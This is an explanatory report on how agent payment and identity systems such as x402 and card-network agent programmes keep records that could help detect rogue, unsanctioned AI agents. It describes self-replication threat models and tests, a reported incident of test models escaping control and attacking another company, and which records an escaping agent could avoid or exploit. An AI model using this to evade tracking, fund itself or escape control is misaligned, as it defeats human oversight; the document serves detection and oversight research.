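# What agent payment and identity systems could reveal about rogue AI agents

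## What a rogue agent must pay for, and who keeps the records

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by using other software. It browses websites, runs code, sends messages and, increasingly, pays for things. During 2025 Coinbase, Google, Visa, Mastercard and other companies released systems that let agents make payments and prove to a merchant or website whose agents they are. All these systems produce records, some held by card networks and banks, some by cloud and web companies, and some stored on public blockchains, which are shared ledgers that anyone can read. Because the records cover what agents do outside the machines they run on, they may also help people notice agents that nobody has authorised.

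A rogue agent, in a narrower sense than newspapers use, is an AI agent that runs and acts without the permission of any person or organisation responsible for it. A fraudster's agent is not rogue in this sense because it has a principal, a person or organisation that it acts for and that answers for it, even if the principal is in hiding. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, described a borderline case from July 2026, in which models that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked another AI company. Nobody had permitted what those agents did, but a known company had started them and later published an investigation. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes full escape, which was still hypothetical in October 2026, from breaking into systems and breaking out of them, both of which have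 happened. Designers of detection methods therefore have no confirmed case of full escape to test them on.

### What it costs to run without a sponsor

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, set out its rogue replication threat model in 2024. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's work, lists what an agent would have to do without human help: make money, acquire computing resources, install and maintain copies of itself on new systems, and adapt to changing circumstances and security measures. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Google DeepMind and academic researchers had already described a similar process in May 2023, in which revenue buys resources, resources run more copies, and the copies bring in more revenue.

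The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests, measures the abilities an agent would need to replicate itself. The agent must obtain its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), copy itself onto new computers, get money or computing power to run the copies, and keep its access while evading recapture. In mostly simulated settings, the best models navigated cloud providers' websites, rented suitably sized machines and handled cryptocurrency transactions. All of them failed a mock "know your customer" (KYC) check, which financial firms use to verify a customer's identity. The task required a selfie and a matching photograph of a fabricated identity card. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built the tests, concluded that the models did not then pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. The Institute expected newer image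 generators to raise KYC scores substantially, so the 2025 failure is weak evidence about models at the end of 2026.

The fullest recent account of the costs comes from Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. Their subject is an AI system that acquires and spends its own resources and needs no continuing human participation. A developer might release one deliberately, as an experiment or for profit, and then walk away. Such an agent funds itself when its expected revenue over some period at least covers its costs:

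$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq M + T + S + F + W$$

$\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the expected revenue. On the other side, $M$ is the cost of inference (running the model), $T$ is the cost of outside tools and paid model services, $S$ is rent for servers and storage, $F$ is cryptocurrency transaction fees, and $W$ is money wasted on failed attempts. Purchased data would fall under tools. Human labour has no separate term, though Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a platform on which agents already hire people for physical tasks.

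Evidence on whether agents can cover these costs is scattered, and some of it comes from the people selling or running the systems. One model developer, MiniMax, reports running costs of about a dollar an hour, or $168 for a week of continuous use. Qu and colleagues also cite a developer whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. An agent with that cost and that income would have about $30 left for hosting, tools and mistakes. Other results are poorer. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark of freelance jobs, the agent Manus had a success rate of 2.5%, although models have changed a good deal since. In *OpenLife* (2026), an experiment with long-running agents, it took about 85 days for an agent to earn any income outside an assigned task, when a stranger bought its book of essays for $5. The large sums come from speculation. *Giving AI Agents Access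 to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) describes an agent called Terminal of Truths that received a wallet holding a joke token and promoted the token until the holding was worth over $1 million.

Qu and colleagues concede that an agent's costs may exceed its revenue for now, and think this explains why no fully self-sovereign agent exists. They add that an agent need not make a profit all the time or on everything it does, and that one narrow line of work could be enough. This suggests that a rogue agent's payment records are at least as likely to show a trickle of small, ordinary-looking purchases as a conspicuous fortune.

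An agent could also steal some of what it needs. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a research prototype of a computer virus that breaks into machines and runs its AI model on their graphics processors, which leaves no purchase to find. Theft gets harder as the model gets bigger. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that a rogue frontier system would have to steal or recreate its own weights and might need specialised infrastructure and far more hardware.

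Money alone does not free an agent from control. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls it a misconception that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, because the wallet automates payment but whoever administers the servers can still switch them off. Qu and colleagues describe the same weakness at the second of their four levels of independence, where an agent covers its own costs but still depends on one host or on an account that requires an identity. The agent escapes that dependence only once it can start new copies faster than others take them down.

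Every seller an agent buys from keeps records. A cloud host has the customer's account details, the payment method and the machine's network traffic. A company that runs a model for customers can see all of the model's inputs and outputs. A data vendor logs requests, and a labour platform stores the messages between the hirer and the worker. A payment record contains much less, typically two parties, an amount and a time, but one payment system may serve all of these sellers, so its records can cover more of them. If an agent rents a server with cryptocurrency, the blockchain shows the transfer and the host knows what the machine did, but neither record is very informative until someone combines them. In this report, an observation point is a place where such records accumulate, and an operator is the company or body that runs a payment or identity system.

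### Keys, wallets and tokens

Most of the new systems rely on public-key signatures. Software generates two linked numbers, a private key that the holder keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The holder uses the private key to sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature is valid and that nobody has altered the message since. A valid signature proves that the signer had the private key. It doesn't prove who the signer is, or whether the signer is a person or a program, since either can hold a key.

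A wallet is a key pair that controls funds on a blockchain. The public sees only its address, a string of characters. To pay, the holder signs an instruction to move funds, and the computers that maintain the blockchain carry it out if the signature is valid. Creating a wallet requires no bank or proof of identity, so an agent can create one, or a thousand, in moments. A wallet is usually linked to a person later, for instance when somebody exchanges its funds for ordinary money at a firm that performs KYC checks.

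A stablecoin is a blockchain token whose issuer aims to keep it at the value of a currency, so buyers and sellers avoid bitcoin's price swings. Circle issues USDC, the dollar stablecoin used for nearly all payments over x402, Coinbase's protocol for paying inside a web request. Qu and colleagues stress that nobody can disable a wallet at the level of the blockchain protocol. Circle can still freeze the USDC at a given address, even though the wallet's keys keep working.

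In card tokenisation, the card network replaces the card number with a substitute, called a token, and keeps the table that links the two. It can restrict a token to one device or merchant, so a thief gains little by copying it. People who pay by phone already use such tokens. Each token is linked to an account at an issuing bank, which has checked the account holder's identity.

### How software paid before 2025

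Software bought things long before agents did, but a person set up the payment. A developer opened an account with a service, entered a card and received an API key, a secret string that the developer's program attached to every request. The service counted the requests and billed the card. Payment systems on shopping sites assumed a human "directly clicking 'buy' on a trusted website", according to the documentation of Google's *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*.

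This arrangement tied nearly every payment to somebody with a bank account. It was much worse at showing what had made the request, since a person, a simple script and an AI agent using the same card all look alike to the bank. x402 weakens the tie between payments and account holders. Allen, Whiteside and colleagues, writing for the web company Cloudflare in *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*, say programs can pay "without the need for accounts, subscriptions, or API keys". Cloudflare had a commercial reason to want this, because sites on its network were sending bots and crawlers over a billion "Payment Required" responses a day, and those programs had no standard way to pay.

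### Early proposals for agent identifiers

Researchers proposed identifiers for agents before the payment companies took an interest. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested three measures: identifiers showing which agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs held by the companies that deploy agents or sell them services.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session or one running agent with one user, rather than for a whole model such as GPT-4. The ID contains a unique string and a set of attributes, which might include documentation of the system, a record of past incidents and links to any agent that created the instance. According to the paper, the identifiers that services already had are too coarse. An API key identifies a user or a device at one service and cannot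 connect an agent's behaviour across several. A user account does not distinguish between one customer's agents. An AI system's name in a request does not prove which system sent it, because anyone can type the name.

An ID is worth checking only if it can't be altered in transit, forged in the issuer's name, or used by another agent. Chan and colleagues thought the case for IDs was strongest where an agent contacts people or moves large sums. They suggested that financial services slow down agents without IDs but still serve them.

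Their scheme depends on a deployer, a company that runs the agent for its user and can issue the ID. They left open how people who run agents on their own or rented hardware would obtain one. A rogue agent would have no legitimate deployer, so its best chance of getting an ID would be to steal or borrow one. IDs would therefore help mainly by making agents without them stand out, increasingly so as more legitimate agents carry them. But a great many ordinary scripts carry no ID either.

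Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) widened the plan in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They describe identity binding as authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the link private and disclose it when there is cause, much as internet providers release subscriber details in a criminal investigation. They also proposed agent channels, which are separate entrances to a digital service for agent traffic. The service could then monitor that traffic or shut it off without locking out human customers. They acknowledged that monitoring a channel would miss incidents among agents that did not use it, and that steering agents towards one could become harder as they learn to operate websites made for people.

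*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) presents attribution, the linking of an agent's activity to its principal, as a newly emerging problem. It proposes planting distinctive text where an agent will read it, so that the model's vendor can search for that text on its own systems. This would not work for an agent that runs its own copy of a model, because no vendor would be able to do the search.

### The systems launched since April 2025

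| Date | System or body | Launched by | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Agent Pay | Mastercard | Card payments by registered agents |
| April 2025 | Intelligent Commerce | Visa | Card payments by agents |
| May 2025 | x402 | Coinbase | Payment as part of a web request |
| September 2025 | Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google | Signed proof of what a user authorised |
| October 2025 | Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) | Visa | Signed proof to merchants that Visa approves an agent |
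| July 2026 | x402 Foundation | Linux Foundation | Shared governance of x402 |
| 2026 | Agent-payment standards | FIDO Alliance | Shared standards, under the industry body behind passkeys |

These systems were developed for commerce. Mastercard (2025) promised registered and verified agents, consumer control over purchases, and help with fraud and disputes. AP2's documentation addresses how a merchant can know that a user authorised a purchase, and who is accountable if it goes wrong. Both assume that the agent has a user. Their designers did not set out to deal with agents that have none, so any evidence of such an agent would be a by-product.

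The companies involved overlap heavily. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced that the x402 Foundation was operational with 40 members, including Coinbase, Circle, Cloudflare, Google, Amazon Web Services, Stripe, Mastercard and Visa. An investigator would therefore have a fairly short list of companies to approach, though membership does not require them to pool their records.

### Four tests for an observation point

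How much an operator could learn about rogue agents from its records depends on four questions.

Payment operators can see only the activity that passes through their own systems. Mastercard cannot see a stablecoin payment that never touches a card, and no payment operator sees computing power that an agent has stolen.

The operator can recognise a registered agent's activity on a card network, but cannot tell from a wallet address whether a transfer came from a person, a fixed script or a language model.

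A bank-backed account can usually be traced to a name, though the name may be stolen or belong to someone paid to lend it. A missing name is weak evidence that an agent has no principal, because many people use wallets anonymously. It starts to count only after someone has searched for a principal and found none.

Payment records can expose a rogue agent only if someone examines them. Any researcher can read a public blockchain, but they need a reason to look at one address among millions. Bank staff review transactions every day for fraud, money laundering and sanctions breaches, but an agent that buys its own server time with money it earned honestly might show no sign of any of these.

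## What an x402 payment shows, and to whom

Of the systems launched in 2025, x402 requires the least of a buyer. The buyer needs only a wallet, according to Cloudflare's developer documentation. An agent without a principal could therefore pay as easily as any other agent. Even a one-cent payment leaves records in several places, with different details in each, and how much anyone could learn about the agent depends on those records.

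### A one-cent purchase

*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that queries a paid weather service for 0.01 USDC. The agent first sends an ordinary web request, which shows the seller's server the URL (web address) the agent wants, the time, and the IP address of the machine that sent the request.

The server replies with HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", and the terms of sale, in a format that *x402 Specification v2* defines. The terms must include the resource's URL and the ways the buyer can pay, and may include a description of the resource. Each payment option specifies a blockchain, a token, a price, the seller's wallet address and a time limit, which is 60 seconds in the specification's example. The price of one cent appears as 10000, because the smallest unit of USDC is a millionth of a dollar.

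The agent's software picks an option and signs an authorisation. On Base, the blockchain with the most x402 payments, the authorisation follows EIP-3009, a standard that lets a token holder sign permission for a transfer that somebody else submits. The signature covers six fields.

| Field | Value in the specification's example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| from | A wallet address | The payer |
| to | A wallet address | The recipient |
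| value | 10000 | The amount, here $0.01 |
| validAfter | 1740672089 | Start of the time window, in seconds since 1970 |
| validBefore | 1740672154 | End of the window, 65 seconds later |
| nonce | 32 random bytes | A number that works only once, so nobody can reuse the authorisation |

The software then repeats its original request with the signed authorisation in a header. The seller usually leaves the checking to a facilitator. The seller's server forwards the buyer's message and the seller's terms to the facilitator's "verify" endpoint, a web address that accepts calls from other programs. The facilitator checks that the signature is valid, the payer has enough USDC, the amount covers the price, the time window is open and the recipient matches the seller's terms. It also simulates the transfer to check that it would go through. It replies with a verdict and, normally, the payer's address,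 before anything is written to the blockchain.

If the facilitator reports that the payment is valid, the server prepares the weather data and sends the same messages to the facilitator's "settle" endpoint. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the USDC contract, the program on the blockchain that keeps USDC balances, and pays the network fee. The contract moves the cent from one address to the other and will reject that nonce if it is used again. After the blockchain confirms the transfer, the facilitator returns a transaction hash, a unique reference to the transfer, and the server sends the agent the data and the hash. The whole exchange takes seconds.

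The *Facilitator* page of x402's official documentation gives that order of events, but not all sellers follow it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* that early versions of Coinbase's software kit for Flask, a framework for building websites, delivered the goods right after verifying a payment, whether or not it later settled. Li and colleagues obtained 248 deliveries for a single payment in a test on a live endpoint. The blockchain can therefore show fewer transfers than there were purchases, and an agent that exploited such a flaw would leave most of the evidence in the seller's logs.

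### A wallet address and no name

The fields in this exchange describe only the goods, the money and the wallet, not the agent, the model it runs on or its principal. Only the payer's address identifies the buyer. An agent could use a new address for each purchase, but it would first have to move funds there, and that transfer would be public.

Several fields are optional, including the seller's description of the resource, its file type and any error message. The most important optional field is the URL in the buyer's reply. Wang and colleagues show that in version 1 of the protocol, the seller included the URL among the payment terms in its own call to the facilitator. Version 2 requires the URL in a separate part of the 402 response, but the protocol lets the buyer's software either copy that part into its reply or leave it out. The specification's examples include it, and a facilitator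 will usually receive it.

The URL is also unsigned. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the signature fixes the recipient, amount, nonce and expiry time, but not the item on sale, so a buyer can sign a payment for one item and attach it to a request for another at the same price. When the researchers examined the official software kits, the Python and TypeScript versions did not check for this, the Java version compared the request with the unsigned URL, and the Go version relied entirely on the facilitator. The URL in a facilitator's records is therefore only what the buyer's software put there, and the seller's log of the request is better evidence of what the buyer received.

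Optional extensions can add to the record. x402's documentation lists one that lets a buyer prove ownership of a wallet to return to content it has already paid for, one that produces signed offers and receipts, and one that attaches an identifier to a payment so that a retry doesn't charge the buyer twice. These make it easier to link visits and payments to one another or to one wallet, but they don't link the wallet to a person. The protocol lets buyers add information to an extension that a seller advertises, so a seller could use one to ask agents who they work for, but the core protocol has no way to check the answer.

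### Who holds which part of the record

| Holder | What it receives | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | The full request, the IP address, the answer served, the payer's address, the amount, the transaction hash | The buyer's dealings with other sellers, apart from what is public |
| Facilitator | Payer, recipient, amount, time window and nonce, usually with the URL and any description, across many sellers; failed attempts too | The agent's IP address and the answer served |
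| Public blockchain | Payer, recipient, amount, time, nonce, and the address that submitted the transfer | The URL, the IP address, and any mark of x402 or of an agent |
| Token issuer | The public record, plus details of its own customers | The URL, unless it also acts as facilitator |
| Wallet provider, if there is one | The account behind the wallet and each authorisation it signs | The answer served |

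Of these five, the seller is best placed to connect a wallet with an IP address, because the transaction hash lets it match a line in its log with a transfer on the blockchain. Somebody who notices a suspicious wallet on the blockchain can look up which sellers it paid, ask one of them for the IP address behind the transaction and, if that IP address belongs to a cloud company, ask the company who rented the machine. Each request works only if the business agrees to help or a court orders it to.

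A facilitator can connect purchases from many sellers, but the agent never contacts it to make a payment. Fireblocks, a company that stores cryptocurrency keys for businesses, tells merchants that "customer traffic never passes through the facilitator". The facilitator therefore gets the IP address of the seller's server, not the agent's. The facilitator may well know who the seller is. Coinbase, for example, requires each call to its verify endpoint to carry a credential made with the caller's secret API key.

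Facilitators also receive payment attempts that never become payments. When a wallet has too little money, the verify endpoint returns the code "insufficient_funds", usually with the payer's address, and the seller has no reason to settle the payment. An agent running out of money and trying one seller after another would leave a series of these refusals at the facilitator, but only a nearly empty wallet on the blockchain.

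Coinbase may receive a search request from an agent before the agent buys anything, because Coinbase runs the Bazaar, a public catalogue of x402 services that software can search. The agent's machine sends the search directly to Coinbase, which could log the IP address. The search does not require a wallet address, so Coinbase would have to link it to a later payment by timing and choice of seller.

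Anyone can read the blockchain record, but it is hard to interpret. It doesn't mark which transfers are x402 payments, so Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, had to infer them. On Base, they counted USDC transfers that used a signed authorisation and were submitted by a known facilitator. The facilitator's address appears as the sender of the transaction, and the payer's address appears only in the transfer details, so a careless reader could mistake Coinbase, a facilitator, for the buyer in most x402 payments. Coinbase spread its submissions over 40 addresses. Solana, the other main blockchain for x402, does not label authorised transfers in the same way, so the researchers counted every USDC transfer for which a known facilitator had paid the fee. On both blockchains, the method misses payments handled by facilitators that nobody has listed.

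The Bazaar helps outsiders identify recipients, because each listing includes the wallet address that receives the money. Ling and colleagues found that 25,163 listings for Base used just 811 addresses, one of which appeared in 10,035 listings, so an address may reveal the seller but not the product. About 30% of the x402 payments they identified on Base, by value, went to addresses listed in the Bazaar. An outsider would need help from the seller or the facilitator to learn what the other payments bought.

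Circle, which issues USDC, can read the same public record as anyone else and has details of the customers who buy USDC from it directly. It also acts as a facilitator. *Verify an x402 payment payload* documents Circle's verify endpoint, which has fields for the resource's URL and description, so Circle can receive more information about sales that go through that endpoint than about other USDC transfers.

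Some agents pay from a wallet whose keys a company holds, a service Fireblocks also offers. The wallet provider has a customer account and handles every authorisation the agent signs, and it is the most likely of the five to know the principal. An agent that generates its own keys has no wallet provider, so this row of the table is empty.

An agent that sells services leaves a longer trail than one that only buys. It must have a URL where customers can reach it, and it needs API credentials to use Coinbase's facilitator. If the seller's server advertises the necessary metadata, Coinbase adds the service to the Bazaar once a payment settles. A rogue agent's earnings could therefore be easier to trace than its spending, unless it settles its customers' payments itself.

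### What a URL can give away

The URL is the most informative thing a facilitator receives, because it may show what a payment bought, such as a weather forecast, a search result or a few seconds of computing time. The amount and the two addresses show only how much one wallet paid another. An investigator looking for an agent that maintains itself would be especially interested in purchases of server time and model access.

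URLs can also contain personal details. *Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) notes that the seller and the facilitator both receive resource URLs and descriptions in a form they can read before any money moves, and that the protocol does not restrict what these contain. A request for medical records might have the patient's name in the URL, and a request for account data might have an email address. Stantchev argues that a facilitator that handles such data is a processor under European data protection law and needs a contract to that effect, which most deployments lack.

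The paper shows where the data goes but does not measure how often it is personal. Stantchev wrote a filter that removes personal details before a payment request leaves the buyer's machine, and tested it on 2,000 invented sets of metadata, 36% of which contained a planted name, email address, bank account number or similar detail. That 36% is an estimate of the share in real traffic. Each set also included a "reason" field, which version 2 of the specification does not have. Researchers cannot find the true rate from blockchain data, because the URL never reaches the blockchain. Only sellers and facilitators could measure it, and none has published a figure.

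In the recommended setting, the filter caught 83% of the planted details but only 55% of the names. Language software recognises a name partly from the surrounding sentence, which a URL doesn't have. If buyers adopt such filters widely, facilitators will receive less information, and the first details to disappear will be email addresses and account numbers, which are among the most useful for attribution.

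It is also unclear how long facilitators keep the data they receive. The specification covers the messages but not their storage, and Stantchev notes that neither sellers nor facilitators advertise a retention policy. A transfer stays on the blockchain indefinitely, but if an investigator finds it a year later, the facilitator may already have deleted the URL.

### How much one facilitator covers

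Published figures for Coinbase's share of x402 payments range from about a third to nearly two thirds.

| Source | Period | Blockchains | Largest facilitator | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | October to December 2025 | Base and Solana | Coinbase, 64% | No percentages given |
| Ling and colleagues, *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | Base | Coinbase, 63.54% | PayAI 17.2%, Daydreams 8.6% |
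| Ling and colleagues, *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | Solana | Dexter, 67.72% | PayAI 29.5%, Coinbase 1.7% |
| Ling and colleagues, *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* | Dashboard snapshot of 16 May 2026 | Base, Solana, Polygon and others | Coinbase, 32.7% | Dexter 24.7%, PayAI 13.5% |

The choice of blockchains explains most of the gap, because Coinbase dominates Base but has very little of Solana. On the dashboard behind the 32.7% figure, Base had 54% of x402 activity, Solana 35% and Polygon 10%. If Coinbase had 63.54% of the Base activity, 1.7% of the Solana activity and none of the Polygon activity, its overall share would be 35%, close to the dashboard's figure. The same calculation gives Dexter 24%, against 24.7% on the dashboard. It gives PayAI about 20%, against 13.5% on the dashboard, so the two sources must differ in other ways too.

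The counts may differ in the period they cover, which *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* does not give for its percentages. Coinbase began charging for settlements on 1 January 2026, and x402 payments on Base dropped sharply at the same time. A count of only recent months could well give Coinbase a smaller share than one that included the busy end of 2025. The figures in the table are not enough to show that Coinbase's share has fallen.

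Figures for each blockchain would be more useful to an investigator than an overall share. Coinbase, PayAI and Daydreams together submitted 89% of the settlements that Ling and colleagues counted on Base, and Dexter and PayAI submitted 97% of those on Solana. Four companies could therefore account for most of the known traffic. But much of that traffic is payments between wallets under linked control, so a company's share of real purchases may be quite different.

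The seller chooses which facilitator handles a payment, so buyers have little say. Wang and colleagues found that only 6.77% of the 53,576 seller addresses in their data used more than one facilitator. A single company therefore usually holds a seller's history, while records of an agent's purchases are spread across the facilitators of all the sellers it buys from. The blockchain lists every settled transfer for a given wallet, but not the URLs. A rogue agent that wanted to keep its purchases from Coinbase would have to avoid sellers that use Coinbase as their facilitator, which would rule out a large part of the market on Base.

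The facilitator is optional, according to the x402 documentation. A seller that checks signatures and submits transfers itself keeps the records of the URL and any failed attempts on its own machines. Fireblocks supplies facilitator software that merchants can run themselves, with a payments database, and one installation can serve many merchants. Anyone can start a facilitator, and there is no official register of them.

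Self-hosting and unlisted facilitators together accounted for at most about 2.5% of the number of authorised USDC transfers on Base up to June 2026. Ling and colleagues found 5,587 addresses that had submitted at least one such transfer. Only 129 belonged to the 30 facilitators they could list, and the rest submitted about 2.5% of the transfers. Some of the rest were probably sellers settling their own x402 payments, and others had nothing to do with x402. The limit does not cover other tokens or the other transfer methods that Coinbase's facilitator now supports.

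### Batches, sessions and attribution codes

Coinbase charges $0.001 for each blockchain transaction after the first 1,000 in a month. That is a tenth of the price of a one-cent sale and the entire price of a $0.001 call, so sellers of very cheap services have a strong reason to put fewer payments on the blockchain.

Batch settlement uses a payment channel, which lets two parties exchange many payments and record only the totals on the blockchain. The buyer puts money into the channel and issues a voucher for each purchase. The facilitator checks the vouchers without using the blockchain, at no charge, and later claims them together. One transaction can cover thousands of payments. Coinbase offers batch settlement on Base and similar blockchains but not on Solana.

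Anyone who looked up such a transaction would see a total, with the deposit recorded separately, but could not tell whether the agent had made its purchases steadily through the night or all within a minute. The facilitator would still have handled every voucher. Batching therefore leaves this detail in a company's records instead of on the public ledger, and an outside researcher can see those records only with the company's consent.

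There was little sign of this in the period to June 2026. Ling and colleagues found an average of 1.015 settlements per transaction in the sample they checked on Base, so the public record still had nearly one transaction for every payment they could identify. But they counted signed transfers, and their method could have missed vouchers entirely.

The Machine Payments Protocol, from the payment company Stripe and Tempo Labs, raises the same difficulty. API Evangelist, a site that catalogues web standards, describes it and x402 as two answers to what should happen when a machine asks for something that costs money. In the protocol's session payments, a buyer commits funds at the start and draws on them over many requests. The public record of a session would show the buyer's total spending, and anyone who wanted a record of the individual purchases would have to ask the seller or the payment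 provider.

x402 itself need not use a blockchain at all. The second version of the specification allows a seller to state its price in an ordinary currency and suggests labels for bank transfer networks in the United States and Europe. A payment of that kind would leave nothing for the public to read, but it would go through a bank, which has to know its customer.

Attribution codes, by contrast, add to the public record. For settlements on Base and similar blockchains, Coinbase's facilitator can attach codes that identify the seller's application, the buyer's software or any intermediary, and the facilitator itself. These codes make a transfer much easier to recognise as an x402 payment, and researchers could use them to sort payments by application without guessing from addresses. The codes are optional, and sellers and buyers configure their own. They identify software, which may have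 thousands of users, rather than the principal of a particular agent. A rogue agent would have no reason to supply a code, but the seller might still include its own, which would identify the application the agent had paid.

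## What card networks see when a registered agent pays

An agent can make an x402 payment from a wallet it created moments earlier. But to pay through Mastercard Agent Pay or Visa Intelligent Commerce, it needs a card that a bank has issued to someone, and the company that runs it needs the card network's approval. So the networks and banks know a good deal about an agent before it buys anything. These requirements also exclude an agent that has neither a cardholder nor an approved company behind it.

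### Who approves an agent

Mastercard registers and verifies an agent and gives it a unique identity before it can use the network. Fourez (2025), writing for Mastercard in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, describes this process but gives no criteria for passing the checks.

Visa has published more of its procedure. Its developer documentation distinguishes an agent provider, which runs a single branded agent, from an agent enabler, an intermediary that connects the agents of several providers. When an enabler signs up a provider, it must submit the provider's legal name, website, city, country and contact email. It must also supply a business number, such as a tax number, or details of the provider's relationship with an acquirer, the bank or processor that handles a merchant's card payments. The form gives the applicant's type as "AI_AGENT". Before an agent can handle real money,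 its company must work through a test environment and a certification environment, with Visa's approval at each stage. The company must also join the Visa Agent Registry Service, which lets Visa check the agent's signature when it asks for payment credentials.

A provider that connects directly to Visa has a Token Requestor ID, which identifies it whenever it requests a token. A provider that connects through an enabler has no such ID. Instead, the enabler uses its own ID and adds a relationship ID to every call, which Visa can use to tell the providers apart. A bank that received only the Token Requestor ID would know the enabler but not the company whose agent was paying.

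Outsiders can't easily judge how strict Visa's vetting is. In October 2025 Rubail Birwadker, Visa's global head of growth, told VentureBeat that approved agents met Visa's "standards for trust and reliability" but did not detail them. Visa also declined to say how many agents it had approved or how long vetting took. The published steps establish who a company is and whether its software works with Visa's. They don't include a check of each running copy of an agent, so one approval may cover many copies. Chan and colleagues proposed identifying agents much more finely, with a separate ID for each instance.

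### How a cardholder links a card

Visa illustrates enrolment with an imaginary cardholder, Julie, who adds her card to an AI agent she already uses. She verifies her identity with the bank that issued the card and creates a passkey, a cryptographic login tied to her device. Visa then issues a token that works only for that agent's purchases on her behalf. When Julie chooses a pair of shoes, she approves the purchase with her passkey, and the agent retrieves payment credentials for that amount at that merchant. It enters them in the merchant's guest checkout form, or sends them through an API if the merchant has one.

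In Visa's design, the network checks the agent's request for credentials against Julie's instruction, and later checks the merchant's request for payment against the credentials. The second check depends on recognising the merchant, which Visa listed as still to be arranged. The agent and the acquirer supply different identifiers for the merchant, and Visa needed a way to link them.

Mastercard's agentic token does a similar job. The agent enters it in the ordinary card fields of a checkout page, in a format Mastercard calls a Dynamic Token Verification Code, so a shop can accept it without new software. Merchants that connect to agents more closely can also receive the contents of the basket, the spending limit, how long the user's permission lasts, and whether the agent was assisting the user or buying autonomously. Fourez and Haymond (2025), in *Making agentic AI commerce a reality with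 embedded, trusted payments*, wrote that Mastercard ties every transaction, including recurring payments, to a specific authorised interaction, so the cardholder can find out which agent acted.

Cardholders do not have to approve every purchase as Julie did. PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers* reported that users can require the agent to get approval for purchases above a chosen amount or from unfamiliar sellers. If that amount is high, the agent could make many purchases before the user looks at any of them.

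Mastercard has also released Verifiable Intent, an open standard for proving what a user authorised, which AP2's mandates also aim to do. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*, it builds on standards from four industry bodies, including the FIDO Alliance, and Mastercard planned to connect it to Agent Pay. A Checkout.com executive said it would let the right parties validate a user's intent "without oversharing sensitive data". A merchant or bank could use the proof to show that an agent had bought something its user never asked for. The proof would be less help if the agent had taken over someone's account and stayed within that person's instructions.

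### From the checkout page to the bank

Once the agent has submitted the token, the payment follows the same route as any other card purchase. The merchant sends the token, the amount and its own details to its acquirer, which forwards them to the card network as an authorisation request. The network looks up the card number behind the token, checks any restrictions on the token, and passes the request to the issuing bank. The bank checks the account, applies its fraud rules, and approves or declines the payment. Its response goes back through the network and the acquirer to the merchant.

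| Party | Which agent platform | Which cardholder | What purchase | Whether an agent paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent platform | Itself | Its own user and the enrolled card | Merchant, amount and the user's instructions | Yes |
| Merchant | Only if it verifies the agent or exchanges data with it | Details from the checkout form, with a token in place of the card number | Amount and goods | Only if it verifies the agent |
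| Acquirer | Not public | The token | Merchant and amount | Not public |
| Card network | Yes, from the token's registration | The card number behind the token | Merchant, amount and the user's instruction | Yes |
| Issuing bank | Mastercard: yes. Visa: possibly, from data sent at token set-up | Name, address and account history | Merchant and amount | Mastercard: yes. Visa: no public field |

Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* introduces a protocol that lets a merchant verify a Visa-approved agent by checking its signature. Some merchants will not need to verify the agent because it is their own. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce*, a guide for businesses on its payment-acceptance platform, describes agents that a merchant builds into its own service and that complete purchases through the merchant's payment system. That merchant would hold both the customer's conversation with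 the agent and the record of the sale.

Mastercard promised in April 2025 that everyone from the consumer to the issuing bank would be able to recognise an agent's transaction. Companies that process payments for banks provide the best public evidence of how this works. SoFi Tech Solutions' *Card Network Mandates* describes a Mastercard change, GLB 12204.1, that took effect on 17 April 2026 and added values to existing message fields. In the data that SoFi passes to banks, the value 08 in the "program_id" field marks an Agent Pay transaction. SoFi expects banks to be able to recognise agent-initiated purchases when deciding whether to approve them, and to identify the agent or wallet involved.

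"Program_id" is SoFi's name for the field. Neither SoFi nor DECTA's *CS MNR 26 Release Notes* (2026), which cover the same change from the merchant's side, identifies which field in Mastercard's messages holds the value. DECTA, which processes card payments for merchants, told its customers that the change required no action. This could mean that its systems pass the new values along or that they never handle them, so acquirers may learn less than issuing banks do.

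Mastercard probably had some way of marking these payments earlier. On 24 March 2026, more than three weeks before the April change, it said in an announcement carried by FF News that participants in its tests of agent purchases with banks in Latin America and the Caribbean "could clearly see and recognize that an AI agent conducted the transaction". A likely explanation is a November 2025 update, also on SoFi's list, that expanded the indicators for digital commerce programmes. Banks were due to receive more detail in the autumn of 2026. Marqeta's *26.Q4 Articles Under Development* (2026) lists new values for the same indicators and a requirement that banks accept data that more clearly shows every third party involved in a tokenised payment.

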